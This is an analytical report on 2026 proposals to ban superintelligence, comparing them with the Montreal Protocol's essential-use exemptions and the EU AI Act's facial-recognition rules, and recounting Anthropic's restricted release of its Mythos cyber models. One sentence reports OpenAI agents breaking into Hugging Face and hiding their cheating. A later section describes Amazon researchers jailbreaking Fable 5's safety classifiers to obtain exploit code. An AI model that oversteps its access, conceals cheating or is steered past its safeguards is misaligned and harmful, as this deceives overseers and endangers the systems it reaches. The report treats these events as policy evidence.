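In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to Parliament on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, Miotti's non-profit, wrote it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a national ban as a first step towards an international agreement, and the group is working with legislators in other countries on similar laws. Sobel writes that more than 125 parliamentarians support the group's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Labour's manifesto promised such rules, but more than a year later the government had still not introduced a bill, according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025).

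ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, in the text ControlAI published before the bill's introduction, makes it a crime to develop superintelligence deliberately or recklessly, or to deploy or run it. It also covers what it calls precursors, which include four skills: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the AI can exercise it without meaningful human control over the important steps. Deliberately trying to make an AI materially better at one of these skills is the same offence as trying to build superintelligence.

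The draft also makes automated AI research a crime if the system acts with "material autonomy". A system does not act with material autonomy if a person specifies or approves its aims and methods before each important stage. The draft sets no standard for that approval, so a company might stay within the law even if its researcher clicked "approve" without reading. Anthropic and OpenAI could probably continue much of their present work in Britain by adding more of these approvals.

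Individuals could face life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would order the destruction of its models, data and equipment. There is no compute threshold. Instead, the home secretary would designate major suppliers of AI computing power, who would have to report suspected crimes and record who their customers were, how much computing power they used and, where known, what they used it for. These rules resemble those that make banks report suspected money laundering. Nothing else in the three proposals has anyone routinely record the purpose of computation.

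The bill is unlikely to become law. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely pass because they lack parliamentary time and government support. Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the government will not support this one, though it is considering narrower measures against risks to national security. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often use private members' bills to draw attention to an issue. ControlAI has had some success in doing that.

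### Whether existing models are already illegal

The US sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, applies the term to any system with abilities that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to have them. Existing models arguably meet this definition, because they write software, translate and solve mathematical problems at least as well as most people, and those tasks are a broad range in the ordinary sense. Matching people is also closer to the usual meaning of AGI than of superintelligence. Even Aguirre, who wants to stop both, sets a higher bar for full AGI than this summary sets for superintelligence.

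By 23 September, the definition required a system to exceed human performance across most domains. This is much closer to the usual meaning, but whether existing models meet it still depends on which humans they are compared with. A frontier model probably knows more than the average adult about most academic subjects. It clearly does not outperform professionals at most of their work, as the tests on freelance projects and Epoch AI's own tasks showed. A prosecutor would want to compare the model with the average adult, while the company's lawyers would want to compare it with professionals.

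The rest of the bill supports the lawyers' reading, because a pause on advanced AI followed by a system of charters would make little sense if all advanced AI were already superintelligence. Casar has also told reporters that "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT." But that remark doesn't bind a court, and Congress could easily remove the doubt by naming the comparison group and a method of testing.

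The second half of the definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can test for that directly, so regulators would have to infer it from lesser abilities such as hacking and deception. The bill treats some of those as "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify its own functions. Roll Call reports that Casar described a ban on systems with these characteristics, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign that the sponsors want officials to watch for. The difference matters because a strict ban on systems that deceive people could cover existing models, whatever the definition of superintelligence. Axios reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating.

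ControlAI's draft defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage British security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. Because this definition does not compare machines with people, a model could surpass every mathematician without meeting it, which is an advantage if the purpose is to ban only dangerous systems. But circumventing the police is far easier than neutralising the army. A model that can break into government networks might already qualify, particularly because the definition, unlike the one for precursor skills, does not require the system to act independently. ControlAI and Sobel had earlier used a stricter definition in a proposed amendment to another bill. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it defined superintelligence as AI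 that could "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Few people would say that an existing model can do all three.

### No exception for emergencies

None of the three proposals has a clear procedure for using a banned system in an emergency. The main text of MIRI's agreement contains no exception for a pandemic or a famine, and the US bill's sponsors mention none in their summaries. ControlAI's draft nearly rules out such an exception. Defendants accused of deliberately developing superintelligence could not plead that their actions "were intended to produce benefits of any kind". The ban also binds the government, so ministers could not build a banned system themselves. The home secretary could issue emergency directions, but only to stop or restrict AI.

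MIRI's agreement leaves one way around the ban. Its council could change the thresholds after the agreement took effect, so the United States and China could jointly allow a larger training run, for example to develop a vaccine. They could do this without public criteria, and countries outside the council would have no vote.

An emergency exception would achieve little unless the system already existed. Training and testing a frontier model takes months, and by then an outbreak could have spread around the world. A government would therefore have to build the superintelligence beforehand and store it, and somebody might steal it or use it without permission. The government would also have to run the system many times to test whether it was safe. Supporters of a ban regard running it as the main danger, so refusing the exception is consistent with their view. Sobel made a related argument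 in Parliament, where he described superintelligence as "an entity in its own right" rather than a tool people could use.

That answer is much less convincing for the weaker systems that the proposals also restrict. A model that can break into a hospital's network on its own can also help the hospital find the weak points first. A developer who trained it for that purpose would probably be improving a precursor skill under the British draft, and could face life imprisonment. A biology model good enough to speed up vaccine design may also be good enough to help design a weapon, so the US bill's precursor rules could restrict it. A necessity test makes more sense for these systems because they are likely to arrive sooner than superintelligence and are almost certainly less dangerous.

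Without a lawful exception, a government facing a crisis would have to rely on older models, change the law or break it. A government that expected many deaths might well break it, and other countries could not easily tell whether its stated reason was the real one. But if the exception were loosely worded, governments would be tempted to declare emergencies in order to use it. The British draft has a procedure for emergency directions that could be adapted. Each direction must state its grounds and the evidence for them, lasts no longer than six months, and can be renewed only after a review and a statement to Parliament. The same conditions could apply to permission to use a named model for a named job, and an independent body could judge whether a safer option would be enough.

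### Lost benefits and rival countries

Critics of a ban point to the cures and defences that more capable AI might provide. Casar answers that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about "medical breakthroughs". Sobel also expects other AI to bring great benefits for science and medicine. They may be right about superintelligence, since nobody has it or knows how to control it. But the US pause would begin at 10²⁵ FLOP, far below superintelligence, and MIRI's prohibition would begin lower still. The sponsors have not explained which benefits they expect to lose from models between those thresholds and superintelligence, or for how long.

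Scher and colleagues are more open about the drawbacks of their agreement, writing that it forgoes beneficial capabilities, gives up the American lead and imposes costs on industry. They also reject the most obvious exemption, letting slightly more capable AI do the research needed to make superintelligence safe. They think early AGIs may be neither trustworthy nor good enough at the work, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous. They would rather leave the research to people, however long it takes. They would consider lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and governments had strong controls on misuse.

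Some people who share the sponsors' fears think the US bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar but called for "a more measured approach". Two bipartisan proposals would do less. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, and the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the government intervene when a model posed a catastrophic risk. Neither would prevent a company from building superintelligence if it passed the audit and could shut the model down. Casar objects to letting companies set their own tolerance for risk, which he says no other industry may do. His argument is stronger against voluntary promises than against compulsory audits.

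The other common objection is that a national ban cannot stop foreign developers. ControlAI's draft does not apply to work done wholly abroad, so a company could escape it by moving a project out of Britain. The US bill would reach more of the leading companies, but Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that a halt in the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Both sets of sponsors reply that they want an international ban too. The US bill would make an international ban national policy and use export controls to slow other countries. The British draft would require ministers to seek a treaty and to hold a ministerial meeting at least every six months. Sobel wants the subject on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

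Sanders compares the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with the Soviet Union. The former British defence secretary Des Browne (2026) argues that agreement should be possible because no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. His argument works if governments agree that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. But a government that believes its own scientists can control it has a strong reason to keep developing it, and would expect its rivals to reach the same conclusion.

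In a House of Lords debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), one peer took encouragement from the Warnock committee, whose work on in vitro fertilisation led to a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos. The committee helped set a worldwide standard before scientists could experiment on embryos past that limit. But a laboratory that broke the embryo rule would have gained little power over anyone else, so it had much less reason to cheat than a developer of superintelligence would.

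## Existing laws that allow only essential uses

MIRI's draft treaty and the two national bills have no clear procedure for exceptions, but some older bans have one. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, stops countries from making certain chemicals except for uses that people cannot yet do without. The European Union's AI Act forbids police to use live facial recognition in public, except for a few serious purposes. Neither law was written with AGI in mind, but both define what counts as necessary and leave the decision to someone other than the applicant.

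### The test for ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, and they destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. From 1 January 1996, developed countries could no longer produce or import them unless the treaty's members agreed that a particular use was essential. The members had settled the criteria in 1992, in UNEP's *Decision IV/25* (UNEP is the United Nations Environment Programme). A use is essential only if

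1. it is necessary for health or safety, or is "critical for the functioning of society", and
2. there is no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for the environment and health.

Even for an essential use, a country may produce or import the chemical only if

3. it has taken every economically feasible step to reduce the use and the resulting emissions, and
4. existing or recycled stocks can't supply enough of the chemical at the right quality.

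The first two criteria match the two parts of a necessity test, since they require an important purpose and no safer way to achieve it. The first excludes little, because the decision counts "cultural and intellectual aspects" as part of the functioning of society, so most exclusions come from the second. The other two criteria limit how much of the chemical is allowed even for an essential use.

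The procedure takes about a year, according to UNEP's *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2005). A company applies to its own government in the autumn, and the government decides whether to nominate the use by 31 January. A technical committee studies the nomination and sometimes visits the factory. By 30 April, an expert panel either recommends the use or reports that it can't. The members discuss the panel's report in the summer and decide in the autumn. An exemption covers a named chemical, a fixed quantity and a set period.

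The applicant has to justify the use by answering 20 questions, including which alternatives it investigated, why they were inadequate, and what it is doing to find others. For most uses, experts review the quantity every year and ask every two years whether the use is still essential.

By 2005 the only uses the panel had recommended were asthma inhalers, laboratory work, firefighting in Russia, and some cleaning and bonding work on rocket motors for the Space Shuttle. It had not recommended servicing refrigerators or certain other medical sprays. The members allowed no new production of halons, a group of firefighting chemicals, in developed countries for 1994, because most applications had substitutes and recycled stocks were large enough. They also narrowed the general exemption for laboratories, which from 2002 no longer covered forensic fingerprinting or testing the tar in road surfaces.

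### Twenty years of exemptions for inhalers

In an inhaler, the CFC propelled the drug into the patient's lungs. The ban began before CFC-free inhalers were available to the huge number of people who needed them, as APCTT's *Complete phase-out of ozone-depleting CFCs*, from a UN technology centre for Asia and the Pacific, recalls. The quantities that the members authorised each year come from UNEP's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions*, here rounded to whole tonnes:

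| Year | Tonnes of CFCs | Year | Tonnes of CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 13,870 | 2006 | 2,039 |
| 1997 | 13,531 | 2007 | 1,928 |
| 1998 | 11,989 | 2008 | 937 |
| 1999 | 9,882 | 2009 | 682 |
| 2000 | 8,367 | 2010 | 2,488 |
| 2001 | 6,793 | 2011 | 1,263 |
| 2002 | 7,134 | 2012 | 908 |
| 2003 | 7,049 | 2013 | 696 |
| 2004 | 7,720 | 2014 | 532 |
| 2005 | 3,321 | 2015 | 258 |

The figures include all essential uses of CFCs, though inhalers were the main one. Exemptions jumped in 2010, when the ban reached developing countries and they needed exemptions too. UNEP's *Essential-use exemptions approved by the Meetings of the Parties* shows 972 tonnes for China that year and 344 for India. UNEP's *Decision XXVI/2* gave China the last exemption for inhalers, 183 tonnes for 2015. The other 75 tonnes that year went to Russia for aerospace work.

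Countries did not always use their full allowances. The members authorised 1,000 tonnes for the United States in 2007, but the US Environmental Protection Agency's rule *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* allowed companies only 167 tonnes. The table therefore shows the upper limit on new supplies, and actual production was probably lower in some years.

The exemption lasted two decades, even though a salbutamol inhaler with a different propellant had gone on sale in Britain in 1994, before the ban began. Salbutamol relieves asthma attacks, but the new inhaler was no substitute for patients who took other drugs or lived in other countries. Companies still had to develop and register replacements for inhalers containing those other drugs, and poorer patients had to be able to afford them. The phrase "technically and economically feasible" was broad enough to cover all of these reasons, as well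 as a company's preference for continuing to sell its old product.

The members gradually tightened the rules. They asked companies to show that they were working on alternatives. Inhalers approved after 2000 had to meet the criteria individually to qualify, and governments were meant to keep no more than a year's supply in stock. Developed countries also had to set a date to stop requesting CFCs for salbutamol inhalers, and a country that submitted no such plan in 2005 would get no further exemptions. The total amount of CFCs authorised fell by more than half that year, although the spread of new inhalers probably contributed.

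In an emergency, the secretariat could authorise up to 20 tonnes between meetings after consulting the expert panel, and then had to report to the members. Governments agreed to the Montreal system but not to the Baruch Plan for atomic energy. The Montreal system was easier to agree on because no government expected to gain power over others by making propellant for inhalers.

### The EU's rule on live facial recognition

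The AI Act's rule on facial recognition is a use limit on AI itself. Companies may build and sell the systems. But Article 5, in force since February 2025 and reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows police to use them live in public places only where this is "strictly necessary" for one of three purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
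- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable
- finding or identifying someone suspected of a listed offence that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

The listed offences include rape, armed robbery, sabotage and environmental crime, according to the annex in Springlex (2024).

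Before each use, the police need permission from a court or an independent authority whose decision binds them. They must present objective evidence or clear indications that the use is necessary and proportionate. The court or authority must consider how serious and likely the harm would be without the system, and what the system would do to the rights of everyone affected. It can approve only the period, area and range of people strictly necessary.

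Before using the system, the police must assess its effects on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. They must also notify two regulators of each use. They can't take action that has an adverse legal effect on someone, such as an arrest, based only on the system's output. The European Commission's guidelines require two trained people to confirm each match separately, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

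In an urgent case, the police may start without permission if they request it within 24 hours, and may register the system afterwards. If the court refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results. The European Commission's *Recital 35*, part of the Act's explanatory text, limits such use to the "absolute minimum necessary" and requires the police to explain why they couldn't ask earlier. Under the guidelines, the Future of Privacy Forum reports, a case is urgent only if it was "effectively and objectively impossible" to get permission first.

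Article 5 doesn't separately require that no other method would work. "Strictly necessary" presumably includes this, but judges have nothing like the Montreal form, on which applicants must explain what they have already tried. A court may therefore find it easier to assess how serious a crime is than whether ordinary detective work would solve it.

### What countries have done with the exceptions

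The exceptions apply only in countries that pass their own laws to use them, and those laws may be stricter than the Act. Sweden's parliament approved such a law in 2026, after gang shootings had killed 23 bystanders in three years. Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition* reports that the technology must be "absolutely necessary" and that police need a court's permission. If, for example, a suspect may leave the country, police can start without permission as long as they apply for it within 24 hours. That seems looser than the Commission's guidelines, since the risk that a suspect will flee doesn't always make it impossible to reach a judge first.

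Germany's Bundestag approved similar powers for the federal police in the summer of 2026. According to Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police*, too few members may have been present for the vote to count, and the Federal Council still had to decide. The Left party warned that the law could normalize excessive surveillance. McConvey (2026) reports in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* that Italy switched on live facial recognition around the start of October, and that the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency is monitoring concerns about privacy and surveillance.

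Legal scholars writing on Verfassungsblog call the exceptions vague and expect them to be hard to apply. *Biometrische Gesichtserkennung* (2026), a German magazine article, argues that they work in practice as general permissions. Police could invoke them at a railway station under a terrorism alert, at a politically charged football match, or in a border region when migration rises. This criticism is strongest for the terrorism exception, because a "foreseeable" threat can last for years, but it is weaker for the Act as a whole, since a court still has to approve each use and limit its time and place.

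Police may also be able to avoid the test by using a slightly different technique. The Act doesn't ban facial recognition on recorded footage, though it imposes other duties on its users. An Irish bill would let police carry out "biometric analysis", a term the Act doesn't define. In Biometric Update's *Irish regulators clash over legal terms in bill on police use*, the senator Alice-Mary Higgins calls this a way to avoid the requirement for judicial approval. The justice minister replied that analysis only sorts footage, whereas identification compares people with a database, and that the Act applies in Ireland whatever the bill says. A rule that reserved AGI for necessary tasks would probably lead to similar arguments over which systems count as AGI.

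The Act requires regulators to report each year how many requests the courts decided and how they ruled. If courts almost never refuse, either the police are choosing their cases carefully or the standard isn't restraining them, and the numbers alone aren't enough to tell which.

### An illustration: thirty days to design a vaccine

In a hypothetical case, a new respiratory virus is spreading through several countries. A national health agency asks to let 50 scientists use a frontier model for thirty days to design a vaccine. The law otherwise forbids anyone to run the model. The agency expects to have a candidate ready for trials within a month with the frontier model, or in four months with older models and specialised protein-design software.

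Under the Montreal criteria, the request easily passes the first test, because a vaccine against a spreading disease is necessary for health.

The second criterion is much harder to meet. Older tools exist and would eventually work, so a strict panel could refuse. But an alternative must also be acceptable for health, and the agency could argue that too many people would die during a three-month delay. This is a good argument only if design is what delays the vaccine. If no factory could make doses for trials until the fourth month, the restricted model would save no time. The panel would also want evidence that the model is three months faster. The obvious way to get it is to test the model on a past outbreak, but that test would itself use the restricted model.

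The agency could meet the third criterion by running the model on isolated computers, giving accounts only to the 50 scientists and recording every request. The "emissions" to minimise would be dangerous answers and stolen copies. The Montreal panel also asks how to make substitutes available as soon as possible, so the panel might require the agency to use the thirty days to improve a narrower vaccine-design tool for the next outbreak.

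The fourth criterion doesn't transfer well to AI. The Montreal Protocol limits production and imports, but countries may freely use chemicals they made before the ban. Read literally, this rule would let the agency run the model without asking, because somebody has already trained it. MIRI's draft treaty similarly stops new training runs but lets people use existing models. This is tolerable for CFCs because stocks run out, but a model can run indefinitely, so an essential-use test for AI would have to cover use as well as production.

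The normal procedure would also be too slow for the agency. If the outbreak began in February, the government would have missed the January deadline, and the members might not decide until the autumn of the following year. The emergency procedure would be quick enough, but somebody would have to choose an equivalent of the 20-tonne limit, perhaps a limit on computing time.

The EU's three purposes concern policing, so they don't include vaccines. The closest is preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life, and an outbreak would count as one. Work on a virus that had not yet infected anyone probably wouldn't qualify, even though starting before an outbreak would save the most time. Lawmakers who wanted to allow such preparation would have to add it to the list.

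A court applying the "strictly necessary" standard would name the virus, the scientists, the laboratory and the dates. It might first grant ten days and ask to see progress before allowing more. It would then have to weigh the deaths that a faster vaccine might prevent against the risk to everyone else if the model failed or somebody misused it. A judge would struggle to estimate either and would need advice from something like the Montreal panel. The agency could meet the impact assessment and registration requirements quickly if it had prepared the documents before the outbreak.

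The 24-hour rule would let the scientists begin at once, but they might not qualify for it, because a month-long project can usually wait a few days for a court, especially one with a judge on call. The penalty for starting too early also works badly here. Police can delete a list of matched faces, but scientists would remember a promising vaccine design, and people could die if it were destroyed. Deleting a dangerous design would help only if nobody had copied it. The rule that two people must confirm a match is easier to adapt, because two scientists could check each design separately before anyone made it.

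The agency would probably succeed under both laws if it could show that design time was the bottleneck. A hospital that wanted the same model for its discharge letters would probably fail under both.

### Where the comparisons fail

An exemption for 100 tonnes of CFCs for inhalers is easy to check, because inspectors can weigh the gas and compare it with the number of inhalers the factory made. The use of a general model is harder to check because it depends on each request. If the 50 scientists each made 100 requests a day, they would make 150,000 in thirty days, far too many for a court to read. One scientist might ask which mutations would let the virus escape the vaccine, which is useful to know both for designing a vaccine and for making the virus more dangerous. Approving the project would therefore do little by itself to prevent misuse, and somebody would have to monitor the requests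 throughout, probably with the help of another AI system.

Facial recognition is a closer comparison because it is software, and the same camera can be used to search for a kidnapped child or a protester. But it only identifies people, so a judge who approves its use knows roughly what it will do, whereas nobody could list in advance everything a general model might produce in thirty days.

Substitutes are also harder to find for AI than for CFCs. The chlorine in CFCs destroys ozone but isn't needed to propel a drug, so chemists could make propellants without it. In AI, the useful ability and the dangerous one may be the same. Another general model that is equally good at designing vaccines may contain as much knowledge about pathogens as the restricted one, in which case switching to it wouldn't reduce the risk.

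The harm from CFCs also grows roughly with the quantity released, so a few hundred tonnes for inhalers did little damage compared with the vast amounts industry once produced. But a restricted model could cause a catastrophe the first time anyone used it, or thieves could copy it during the thirty days and keep it. A small allowance is therefore much less reassuring for AI than it was for CFCs.

An exemption procedure also doesn't stop people who never apply. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned gases. The industry group EFCTC cites an estimate of 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, which is nearly as much as the Montreal Protocol's members authorised for all essential uses of CFCs in 1996. EFCTC says that unregulated production and use in China may be responsible. Scientists could detect these emissions by measuring the atmosphere, as Hydrocarbons21's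 *Ozone-layer recovery continues under Montreal Protocol* describes. A secretly run AI model leaves no such trace, so inspectors would have to find the computers.

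## Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra: cyber abilities reserved for vetted defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, from the public and let about 50 organisations use it to secure their software. No treaty or statute governed the decision, so Anthropic decided by itself who needed the model and for what. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments and an expert panel make such decisions. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely but reserved its strongest cyber functions for vetted defenders. The two companies' arrangements have since become much more alike, mostly because Anthropic loosened its own.

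### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its defensive programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about (zero-days), including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human steering. It also wrote many exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in.

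A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another flaw was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine. The developers of all three have since fixed these flaws.

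Anthropic attributes these skills to the model's general ability at programming and reasoning. Designers can't easily remove a narrow ability that comes from a general one, a difficulty Yudkowsky described on Arbital. The skills are also dual use, since defenders and attackers both begin by finding the flaw. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long and wanted defenders to start first. Its scaling policy, the company's own safety rules, did not require it to withhold the model, so it could reverse that decision at any time. From the start, its stated goal was to release models of this class to everyone once it had adequate safeguards.

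The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised them all up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It expected partners to search their code for flaws, test finished programs, secure devices on their networks and carry out penetration tests, which are attacks made with the system owner's permission. They could also scan open-source software that other people maintain.

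Glasswing did well on the first part of the necessity test, since Anthropic estimated in June that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. It did less well on the second part, because partners apparently did not have to show that an ordinary model would be inadequate. There was some evidence that it would be, as The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview scored 69% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, while Opus 4.8, a model anyone could buy, scored 40%. The gap is large, but a score for exploiting flaws doesn't show how much better a model is at fixing them.

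### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By 2 June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The announcement does not give a figure for how many of these had been fixed. Anthropic writes that the bottleneck is now verifying and reporting flaws and repairing the software, rather than finding them.

CyberScoop reports that people used a different product, Anthropic's code-scanning tool Claude Security, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, when the tool ran on Opus 4.8. The two figures cover different programs and users, so they don't give a repair rate. But they suggest that an unrestricted model could do much of the work that was delaying defenders.

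Mythos Preview may still have been worth using for repairs. Many partners had it write patches, and some used it to check new software before release, when flaws are easiest to fix. Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them is also dangerous, because a list of thousands of unfixed flaws would be very valuable to anyone who stole it. For many flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that lets it prove later what it knew without revealing the details now.

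On the same day, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools, but that a general release would require safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later, it announced that its safeguards were good enough for a general release.

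### Fable 5 and the rerouting of risky requests

On 9 June Anthropic released one model under two names. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the version for everyone and Mythos 5 as the same model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to Glasswing's members.

Fable 5's main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that checked each exchange for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a competing model on Claude's answers. When a classifier flagged a request, Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

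Rerouting applies part of the necessity test automatically, by sending requests to a weaker model when the stronger one might be dangerous. But the classifiers sort requests by how risky they look, regardless of how important they are. A vaccine researcher would usually get the older model, while someone writing advertising copy would get the newest one. This is nearly the reverse of reserving the best AI for necessary tasks. Rerouting makes sense if the main danger is misuse by customers, but does little if the danger comes from running the model at all.

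Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin and expects a user who gets slightly past the classifiers to usually reach only harmless material. The company is most concerned about universal jailbreaks, techniques that make a model behave as if it had no safeguards. Outside testers found none in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. One external partner tried single requests for help with cyberattacks, some combined with jailbreaks from a set of 30 publicly known ones, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

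### Eighteen days under export controls

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in, so it shut both models down for everyone.

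Researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no specific reason and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It argues that developers could hardly release anything if governments recalled models over such narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

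If those tests are right, the Amazon report was a poor reason to withdraw the model, because the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. But the government had some reason to be nervous, because Anthropic had spent two months describing Mythos-level abilities as a threat to public safety, and the safeguards that made the release acceptable turned out to have at least a small gap.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. The order was a very crude way to reserve a model for necessary work, because it would have cut off a foreign hospital's security team but not an American criminal. It also did not cover Mythos Preview, so Glasswing's members could presumably go back to a model that was nearly as good at hacking (69% on ExploitBench against 78% for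 Mythos 5).

The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless programming work than before. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

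*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

To avoid a similar dispute, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. The first score resembles a necessity test because it depends on what other tools can already do. Amazon's finding would have scored very low on it. The scale would bind the government only if officials agreed to use it.

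### From 50 organisations to anyone who passes a check

Anthropic expanded access to Mythos over the following months. In August it made the model's defensive abilities available through security companies' products and Claude Security, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Mythos 5.1 followed in September, and TechSpot reports that Anthropic reserved it for approved cybersecurity and life-science organisations. On 6 October the company replaced Glasswing's selected membership with a programme that anyone on a paid plan can apply to join.

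| Date in 2026 | Who could use Mythos | What everyone else could use |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 named partners and over 40 other organisations | Opus models |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, after security checks | Opus models |
| 9 June | Glasswing members, who could upgrade to Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Nobody could use Mythos 5 | Opus models |
| 1 July | A set of US organisations | Fable 5 with a stricter cyber classifier |
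| August | Also defenders using certain security products | Fable 5 |
| September | Approved organisations, with Mythos 5.1 | Fable 5.1 |
| 6 October | Also individuals who pass verification | Fable 5.1 |
| 9 November | Also Enterprise customers through Claude Security, with Mythos 5.2 | Fable 5.2, with about 55% fewer blocks |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) divides customers into three tiers. In the table below, a red team is a group that attacks its own organisation or a client to find weaknesses.

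| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Responding to attacks, studying malware, checking flaws | Penetration tests and exploit development | Attacking power grids, flight systems or bank transfer networks to test them |
| Applicants | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |
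| Who decides | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |

Anthropic adjusts the safeguards to the tier, so a person with Defense Access gets Mythos with fewer blocks. No tier permits mass destruction of data, extortion, election interference or damage to the physical world. Verification can unlock only dual-use work, such as exploiting a flaw to confirm that it is real. The security company Cycode explains that Anthropic separates this from prohibited work, such as writing ransomware.

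Applicants for Specialized Access must list what they can't do with Red Team Access. This is the closest Anthropic comes to the Montreal Protocol's test of whether alternatives are available, and it probably applies to very few users. In the lower tiers, applicants have to show that their work is legitimate, which is much easier than showing that it needs Mythos.

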